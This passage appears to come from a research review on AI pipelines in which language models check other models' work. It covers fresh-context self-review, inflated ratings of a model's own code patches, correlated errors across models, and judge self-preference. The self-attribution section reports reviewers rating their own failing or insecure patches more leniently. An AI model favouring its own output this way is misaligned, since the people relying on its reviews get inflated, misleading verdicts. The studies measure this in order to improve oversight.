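| Qwen2.5 7B | maths reasoning | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | maths reasoning | 274 | 9.9% |
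| Qwen2.5 7B | factual questions | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | factual questions | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | a second maths set | 138 | 4.3% |

Part of the reason is that the first maths set includes olympiad problems. Without its two hardest sources, the success rates rise to between 10.5% and 12.5%, still far below Llama 3.1 8B's 65.2% on planted GSM8K errors. Even these figures may overstate the benefit of the new position, because the model would probably have got some of the answers right by trying the question again.

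Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on how often a model had the knowledge to catch its own error, and states that the 64.5% does not estimate failures in actual use. The low figures matter more for a pipeline. If the generator was right 80% of the time and a fresh review repaired 10% of the wrong outputs, the review would fix two outputs in every hundred. If it also broke more than two of the 80 right ones (2.5%), the result would be worse than with no review. The three models are small and old, and a stronger model could well repair more of its own errors, but these results give no reason to expect a new session to repair close to 64.5% of them.

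### Ratings of a model's own patches

In many pipelines, the reviewer only scores the output, and the score determines whether the output goes ahead. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how the conversation format affects such scores. They tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on several kinds of task.

The most informative task used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. A model wrote a patch for each bug and rated how likely the patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. Running the project's tests showed whether the patch actually worked. These were therefore the model's own errors, and the researchers did not rely on another model to identify them. They compared three formats:

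- In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one response.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the new-context format, the patch appeared in a user's turn with no sign that the model had written it.

Models tended to rate the same patch higher in the first two formats. The increase was greater for patches that failed the tests, which made it harder to tell working patches from failing ones. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one. Adding a point to every rating wouldn't change AUROC, which falls only when failing patches move up relative to working ones.

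In 100 random pairs of one working and one failing patch, the ratings would put about 1 pair in the wrong order in the comparison format (AUROC 0.99), 11 with the patch in the same turn (0.89) and 8 with the patch in a previous turn (0.92).

However, the paper is unclear about which model gave the ratings behind the 0.99. One passage calls it a baseline on the model's own patches, which would mean that the same model rated them in a new context. But according to the caption to the plot of these ratings, GPT-5 rated its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other. Another passage also names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. If Claude Sonnet 4 gave the ratings behind the 0.99, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 reflects a change of both model and context, so it cannot show how much a fresh context alone would help.

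A separate comparison avoids this problem. For every pairing of a generator with a reviewer, Khullar and colleagues calculated how much a patch's rating rose when the patch was moved from a new context to the reviewer's previous turn. Ratings rose most when a model reviewed its own patch. When another model had written the patch, the increase was often close to zero, even though the format presented the patch as the reviewer's own work. The bias therefore depends on both which model wrote the text and where the text appears.

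A difference in the tasks may explain why Tsui found a blind spot even with text the model had not written. Tsui's models had to interrupt their own turn without being asked, while these models were explicitly asked for a rating. Perhaps a direct request is enough to make a model examine someone else's text properly, but not its own.

Telling the reviewer who wrote a patch made little difference. Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a new context and varied only whether the prompt attributed it to the reviewing model itself, another model or nobody. Each reviewer's average ratings usually differed by no more than about half a point. Telling a model that another model wrote the patch is therefore unlikely to remove the bias if the patch stays in the original conversation, and a reviewer in a fresh context may not need the author's identity hidden.

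The researchers also varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget when it rated the security of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

A biased rating can change what the pipeline does. In one test with insecure patches, a reviewer was five times as likely to approve a patch when the format attributed it to the reviewer as when the patch appeared in a new context. But of ten models that rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, only three became more lenient on average when the format attributed the essays to them, and the other seven became stricter.

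The results also show that testing a same-session reviewer on stored examples can overstate how well it works. In the experiment, AUROC was 0.99 when the conversation presented patches from various models as the reviewer's own, but it fell to about 0.9 when the reviewer rated patches it had really written. A developer therefore has to test the reviewer on its own output.

Khullar and colleagues point out that a follow-up question can be cheaper than a new context because the system can reuse its processing of the conversation so far. How the costs compare depends on the length of the conversation and the provider's prices. The researchers used short tasks and did not test how the bias changes over many turns. They measured only ratings, so their results show that a new context can improve detection, but not whether it leads to better repairs.

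### A direct comparison on longer work

*Cross-Context Review* comes closer to how people use these systems. Song used the 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts mentioned earlier, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. One planted error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

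The results below come from the paper's second version, which corrects the first. All figures are percentages, and the overall F1 is the average of the scores of individual reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | output only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Same session | whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
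| Fresh session with request | request and output | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Second pass in the same session | whole conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. That claim relied on significance tests from run 1, where the fresh reviewer had by far its best result. The fresh reviewer came first only in that run, although this version stated that the ranking was the same in every run. The same-session reviewer did better in run 2, and the fresh reviewer with the request did better in run 3.

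Song also found that a script had written the results of the third same-session run into files, and that 92% of the run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run. Its F1 of 19.4% was the lowest of the three, so excluding it raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1% and removed most of the fresh session's lead.

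After the correction, the only robust difference is between the fresh review and the second pass in the same session. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the two kinds of review were equally good (p = 0.004, adjusted for multiple comparisons). The fresh session's 1.5-point lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Including the doubtful run would have made that lead just significant (p = 0.043), so the main conclusion about fresh and same-session review depends on whether one run belongs in the data. The remaining runs are also hard to verify because the records contain no raw model output.

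The reviews also differed in language. In the paper on this experiment, Song describes the fresh reviews, with and without the request, as English and the same-session reviews as Korean. But in a later 900-session study of reviewers from different models, which reuses the material, Song counts only 20 of the 30 fresh reviews in run 1 as English and describes the other conditions as mostly Korean. English may help the model reason better, but it may also lower the score because the scoring program looked for keywords from a Korean answer key, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

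The robust result may not be due to context alone, because the second pass in the same session also came after the model had already reported a list of errors. That pass produced 5.5 reports per piece of work, of which only 1.1 matched a planted error, and this poor result may come partly from asking the model to review the work again. A fair test of context would compare a first review in each kind of session, and in that comparison the difference was not significant.

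The new session also didn't clearly change which errors the model found. In the 900-session study, Song calculated the overlap between reviews as the number of planted errors found by both, divided by the number found by either. The overlap between fresh and same-session reviews was 59.9%, which falls between the 52.2% for two fresh reviews and the 61.8% for two same-session reviews. If a new session exposed a different set of errors, the overlap between the two kinds of review would probably be lower than the overlap within each kind.

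The experiment may understate how much a fresh session helps with real errors, because its errors were planted. According to Song's logs, the model inserted them in separate sessions after producing the original text, so the same-session reviewer presumably saw no argument for the mistakes. A real error often comes with such an argument, and removing it is one of the main reasons to open a new session. The experiment provides no evidence of how large the advantage on real errors would be.

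Song's paper is itself a small example with errors that nobody planted. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and another session focused on the references found ten more. Seven of the 15 reference entries had invented or incorrect author names. However, the first published version still contained the false claim about the rankings and attributed figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. A reviewer without the underlying data or the cited papers had little chance of noticing either. There was also no same-session review of the draft for comparison.

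Song is the sole author of these papers, which have not been peer reviewed, and one model wrote all the reviews in this experiment. No reviser acted on the reported errors, so the experiment did not measure a repair rate or a break rate.

### Removing the history or the request

The condition in which a fresh reviewer saw the request roughly separates the effect of removing the history from the effect of hiding the request. The same-session reviewer, which had both, scored 27.1%. A fresh reviewer scored 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it. Taken at face value, removing the history did not help, but hiding the request did.

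This is surprising if the history is what biases a reviewer. Song suggests that any material from the original task may bias the review, even a short statement of what the user wanted. But the difference between the two fresh conditions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057), and in run 3 the reviewer that saw the request did better. Song did not test the drop from 27.1% to 23.8% for significance, and those two conditions also differed in language.

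Hiding the request did not make the reviewer worse at finding omissions. It found 19% of the planted ones, compared with 13% for the fresh reviewer that saw the request and 20% for the same-session reviewer. But Song planted the mistakes in work that the model had written to fit the request, so these results provide little evidence about whether a reviewer without the request would catch sound work that answers the wrong question. Where the model is likely to have misunderstood the request, the possible gain of a few points in F1 seems a weak reason to hide it.

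### Asking a fresh reviewer to look again

People who review code or papers often ask the author questions and then read the work again. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether this helps when every step runs in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work either once or twice. In the two-round reviews, the second reviewer saw the work with nothing from the first round, with the first round's questions, or with those questions and answers from a separate author session. The two-round scores combine the findings from both rounds.

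| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms per piece of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 29.7 | 52.9 | 37.6 | 5.2 |
| Second review with earlier questions | 19.7 | 59.1 | 29.3 | 9.2 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 20.4 | 60.7 | 30.3 | 8.5 |
| Second review with nothing from the first | 16.8 | 62.0 | 26.3 | 9.7 |

A second review found more of the planted errors but produced many more false alarms. In the design with questions and answers, the second round found an average of 0.37 more planted errors per piece of work and raised 3.24 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each additional error found. It found no new planted errors in half of the pieces. Song attributes this to pressure on the reviewer to report something after it has found the easier errors.

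The 37.6% for a single review is the average of three new runs, not the 37.2% from run 1 of the earlier experiment. The new runs used a Korean prompt, which kept the reviews in the same language, and a scoring program that was better at matching Korean words. Song attributes the rise from the earlier average of 28.6% to the new scoring. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of errors reported per review also rose, from 4.5 to 9.3, and scoring does not affect that number. The two experiments' F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable. The paper still cites the uncorrected 24.6% for same-session review and presents the fresh session's advantage over it as significant.

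The scoring exaggerates the harm from a second review. When both rounds report the same planted error, the duplicate lowers precision, although a pipeline could easily merge the two reports. Without duplicates, F1 calculated from the average counts is about 41% for one review and 35% for two reviews with nothing passed between them, so the gap shrinks from 11 points to about six. Real errors outside the answer key also count as false alarms, and a second round might find more of these errors. Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and judged them all to be genuine false alarms, which is reassuring, but they are only a small part of the data.

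Giving the second reviewer the earlier questions and answers could also distract it. In a pilot, the prompt asked it to verify the answers as well as review the work. In one case, three of its four new reports criticised the answers instead of the work. A revised prompt told the reviewer to use the answers just for reference, but the average number of false alarms in the pilot fell only from 11.4 to 10.5.

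Extra fresh reviews can still help, depending on how the pipeline combines them. Accepting every error reported by either of two reviews raises recall but also lets through the false alarms of both. Song also tried accepting an error only if at least two of three separate fresh reviews reported it, which gave an F1 of 39.3%. This beat every two-round design but was only 1.7 points above a single review, and it took three times as many review calls. Where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, the higher recall of two combined reviews may be worth having despite their lower F1.

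## How often different models make the same mistakes

A new session gives the reviewer a clean context but no new knowledge. A different model might add some, but a second reviewer is only useful if it catches errors that the first one misses. If both find the same 70% of the errors, the second review finds nothing new.

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share m of the errors, and that c is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss gives no information about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is then

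m² + c·m(1 − m).

The first term is the overlap that independent reviewers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The table uses m = 0.3.

| Correlation c | Both miss, of 100 errors | Only the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 14.25 | 15.75 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 24.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches only half as many of the remaining errors as an independent one would. A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better addition. If it misses half of all errors, but independently of the first reviewer, 15 errors get past both, compared with 19.5 for the stronger but correlated reviewer.

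Two reviewers' misses can correlate even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That is 13% of all errors, compared with the 9% expected if their misses were independent across all errors. Replacing one reviewer with another that finds the same errors hard would not remove this overlap.

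### Programs written by different people

Software engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, any two fail together on one in a million. Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with the idea again.

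*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

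The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. The published test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the programmers gave very similar accounts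 of what they had found difficult. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) describes a development process with diversity requirements and rules to keep the teams isolated. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of this process. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

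*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson's own programs had sometimes failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated. Their critics had not published a test of independence, while a NASA-led study of 20 programs had run one and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson had the stronger statistical argument, but their experiment covered only one small problem, and they did not claim that extra versions were useless.

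In their data, majority voting greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while the average majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, a reduction of about 18 times. Because the programs' failures were correlated, this was much smaller than the reduction of roughly 600 times that independent failures at the same individual rates would have given.

### Shared wrong answers

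*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models, covering over 350. Most of its data are multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

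On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline, however, because models with little else in common can choose the same plausible wrong option. Also, when the answer key is wrong, two models that both chose the right answer are counted as sharing an error.

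Kim and colleagues also estimated how this agreement varies with the models' traits. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average ones. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, and sharing a developer added only 2. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore seems to help a little, but two strong models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes.

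A weaker reviewer isn't necessarily better. A strong model gets fewer questions wrong, so it can share fewer errors with the generator even if the two agree more often when both are wrong.

Models sold under different brand names can also make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

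Kim and colleagues then used the strongest model from each developer as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Suppose a generator gets 20 questions wrong, and the judge gets 10 of those wrong too. If the judge gives the same answer as the generator on 6 of those 10, it accepts those 6 errors. It flags the other 4, but only because its own answers are wrong in a different way. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often most of all for models from the same developer. They underestimated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own were wrong.

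### Similarity after allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA that uses all the answers, not just the shared errors. It subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, then divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

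similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For questions with four options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3. The first term is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both pick the same wrong option. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 81.3% of the questions by chance, and two that are each 50% accurate would agree on 33.3%. If each pair actually agreed on 85%, their raw agreement would be the same, but the similarity would be 0.20 for the more accurate pair and 0.78 for the less accurate pair.

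CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If two models split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options, their top choices differ but their probabilities are nearly the same, so CAPA does not count this as complete disagreement.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to study nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question both as multiple choice and in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate the similarity scores, and the judges marked the written answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

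All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. Part of the difference in scores is deserved, since a capable judge tends to resemble other capable models. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. But they measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect real differences in the quality of the written answers. The study also doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher scores.

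In a separate analysis of 130 models, more accurate models from different developers were more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend agrees with the result from Kim and colleagues, but both teams used the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent.

### Forecasts, estimates, law and calculations

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) extends the comparison to forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. By the standard formula, averaging three such forecasts reduces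 random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives about 1.3.

The 0.77 correlation partly reflects how hard the events were to predict. Two forecasters who answered close to 50% every time would both be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. The 0.77 therefore can't be used as c in the formula for missed errors.

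In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared switching to a different model with running the same model again. They gave 15 small open models 529 questions that call for rough estimates of quantities, and measured errors in powers of ten. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between attempts by two different models, so switching models made the errors more varied but left much of the error shared. No mixture of models beat a group of copies of the most accurate model.

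Newer and larger models also share errors, at least on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

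The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost 10 points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same weight as the best. Correlation clearly did matter, because 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time.

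At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing independently among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore gives little idea of how many errors a good reviewer could correct, though the researchers take it to mean that the group as a whole knew the answers.

The correlations look weaker for everyday calculations. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 problems in areas such as finance, health and physics. When each answer was scored as right or wrong, the correlations between models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Most of the errors were in arithmetic or rounding, and these may be more random than the misconceptions behind a wrong legal answer.

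These correlations are the same kind of measure as c, so the formula applies once it allows for unequal error rates. ChatGPT-5 got 51% of the problems wrong and Gemini 2.5 Flash 37%. At a correlation of 0.38, both would fail on about 28% of the problems, compared with 19% if their errors were independent. Herambourg and colleagues see this as evidence that the models complement each other, which is fair, but even this least correlated pair shares many failures. The figures are not directly comparable with the 60% and 87% above, because here two models count as failing together even when their wrong answers differ.

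### From wrong answers to missed errors

Most of these studies measure whether models give the same wrong answers when they solve a problem themselves. A reviewer instead has to find any errors in an existing answer. Two models that make the same mistakes when solving problems will not necessarily miss the same errors when reviewing.

When checking is easier than solving, the rate at which models give the same wrong answers could overstate how often one would miss another's mistakes. In the logic puzzles discussed earlier, a model could fail to find a solution and still recognise that a proposed one was wrong. A reviewer may also spot a contradiction between two steps of an argument, even if it would have made the same mistake writing the argument itself.

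These results could also understate how often reviewers share mistakes, because reading a wrong answer can mislead a reviewer that would have solved the problem correctly on its own. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 changed 114 right answers to wrong ones after seeing Mistral's solutions. Two reviewers that rarely make the same mistake when working alone might both accept the same persuasive wrong answer.

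The judging experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to real review because the judges assessed written answers. However, Goel and colleagues report each judge's overall scores, not which errors two judges both missed. To measure c directly, researchers must give several reviewers the same texts with known errors and record which errors each one finds, as Song did in the 900-session study.

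## Review by a different model

OpenAI already distributes a plugin that lets users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, send their code to OpenAI's Codex for review. One argument for using a different model as the reviewer is that it may have knowledge the generator lacks, and so recognise an error that the generator would repeat. Another is that, even without more knowledge, it may miss different errors than the generator does. People also suspect that models rate text too highly when it resembles their own.

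These arguments lead to different choices of reviewer. If knowledge matters most, the best reviewer is the strongest model available, even if that is also the generator. If blind spots or favouritism matter, a different model of equal ability should review the generator's work better than the generator does.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output over another model's. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported it for summaries of news articles and found that it correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own summaries. Early tests of self-preference did not check which text was better, so a strong model that rightly preferred its own answers would also have looked biased.

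*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate bias from accuracy. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Models still preferred their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they handled badly. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

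A judge that cannot solve a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers to it is right, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing, without favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by swapping answers. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the competitor, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference, since the question is equally hard both times.

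For example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to reading questions with a probability of 33.5%. The comparison implies a probability of about 41% for other models' wrong answers to the same questions, so the 33.5% alone does not show bias. The control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across reproductions of four earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost their statistical significance.

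Some self-preference remains after the control. On a set of open-ended requests, it was close to zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models but rose with size to 11.9 points for the 32B model. This could be a real bias in larger models, or it could reflect better answers. The control matches answers only by whether they lost to the competitor, and a large model's losing answers may well be better than the losing answers that replaced them. Unlike the 2025 study, Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the remaining self-preference.

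These judges chose between two answers, whereas a reviewer in a pipeline usually sees only one. Still, if a model is about as likely to accept another model's wrong answer as its own, avoiding favouritism is a weak reason to switch reviewers. To justify the switch, the new reviewer would have to be better at judging that question. This result is compatible with the inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues found, which arose mostly when a model rated its own patch inside the original conversation. A fresh session avoids this without changing the model.

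### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models check their own answers and those of related and unrelated models. It tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, which covered maths, common sense, scientific and general knowledge, SAT problems, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. One model, the solver, answered each problem. The verifier, which could be the same model, received the problem and the answer, reasoned about them and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

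In self-verification, the same model produces the answer and verifies it. The verifier gets the answer without the conversation that produced it, so this counts here as fresh-context review with the request. In same-family verification, the two models belong to the same series, such as a small and a large Llama 3. In cross-family verification, they belong to different series. The main comparison covers 21 models that were given later training to follow instructions or reason. The rest are mostly "base" models without that training, used to measure what it changes.

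Lu and colleagues' main measure is

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right, not the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so precision is 54/66, or about 82%. The verifier gain is about 22 points, which is how much more accurate the released answers are than the original 100 if the pipeline blocks the rejected ones.

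Lu and colleagues use verifier gain to predict the results of rejection sampling, in which the solver tries again until the verifier accepts an answer. The prediction depends on how the errors are spread across problems. If the solver has a 60% chance of solving each problem, enough attempts would bring accuracy to about 82%. If it always solves the same 60 out of 100 problems and never the other 40, more attempts don't raise accuracy. In a test with 144 solver–verifier pairs, the predicted gains correlated with the real ones, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. The correlation supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but it doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size.

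Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having a model of a different family check them. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from self-verification because they have already checked their answers while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. These phrases don't prove that a model really checked its answer, and *First Try Matters* found that most such reflections only confirm the existing answer. But comparisons with base models also support the explanation. In both Qwen series, later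 training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their gains from self-verification, while increasing their gains from verifying answers from other model families.

The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the texts into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more like their own, and verifier gain was lower in those pairs.

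Differences in ability could produce part of this pattern. A strong model's own answers contain few errors, and those are presumably hard to spot, but its cross-family score averages over solvers of all strengths, many of which make mistakes that are easier to spot. A solver that is 95% accurate also cannot gain more than five percentage points. Similarity between models is confounded with ability too, because two accurate models will often write similar correct solutions.

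Averaging over all the models doesn't remove the problem. In an invented example, a strong verifier adds 20 points to a weak solver, a weak verifier adds nothing to a strong solver, and each adds 5 points to its own answers. Cross-model verification then adds an average of 10 points and self-verification adds 5, even though only ability affects the gains. The difference between same-family and cross-family gains is better evidence that family matters, because both settings pair models of different sizes.

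Verification also helped more with maths, SAT and Sudoku than with factual questions, just as self-review helped most where answers were easy to check.

All of these results concern selection. Lu and colleagues measured verdicts but did not test revisions based on them, so a verifier that did well in their study could still introduce errors into correct answers when asked to rewrite them.

### Outside reviewers on longer work

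The 900-session study by Song is closer to ordinary review because the reviewers had to list specific errors. It reuses the 30 Korean texts and programs by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each, and adds three outside reviewers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. All figures in the table are percentages.

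| Reviewer | Request shown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | no | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

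GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh Claude session is not statistically significant. Song did not test for equivalence, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than same-session self-review (27.1%). It raised proportionally fewer false alarms than the other reviewers but missed at least three-quarters of the planted errors.

The gap between the best and worst outside reviewers was 8.3 points, more than twice GPT-5.4's lead over Claude. This suggests that a reviewer's ability matters more than whether it is a different model, but the evidence for the gap is weak. An uncorrected test gives p = 0.02, or 0.07 if failed calls count as reviews that found nothing.

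Changing the model had a clearer effect on which errors a review found than opening a new session did. Of the errors found by either of two fresh Claude reviews, 52.2% were found by both. This overlap was 59.3% for two GPT-5.4 reviews with the request. A fresh Claude review had an overlap of 46.1% with one of those GPT-5.4 reviews and 36.5% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash review. The overlap with Flash may be lower partly because Flash found so few errors.

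Song then compared pairs of reviews. In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review without the request found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), significantly fewer (p = 0.006 after correction). Neither reviewer in the mixed pair found the other 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. By the joint-miss formula, the correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

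The 14-point advantage doesn't isolate the benefit of using a different model, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors than Claude. Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors, so any second Claude review was bound to add less. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a four-point difference that is not significant (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

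The results also depend on which runs Song combined. Mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% and Claude pairs 30.0% to 42.7%, so the main comparison uses the best result of each. Song also recalculated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public dataset of older models' responses with labelled errors. There, a mixed pair of reviewers found only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong responses than a same-model pair, a difference that could easily be chance.

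**Code and documents.** The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Work under review | Fresh Claude | GPT-5.4 with request | GPT-5.4 without | Gemini 2.5 Pro without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 37.2 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
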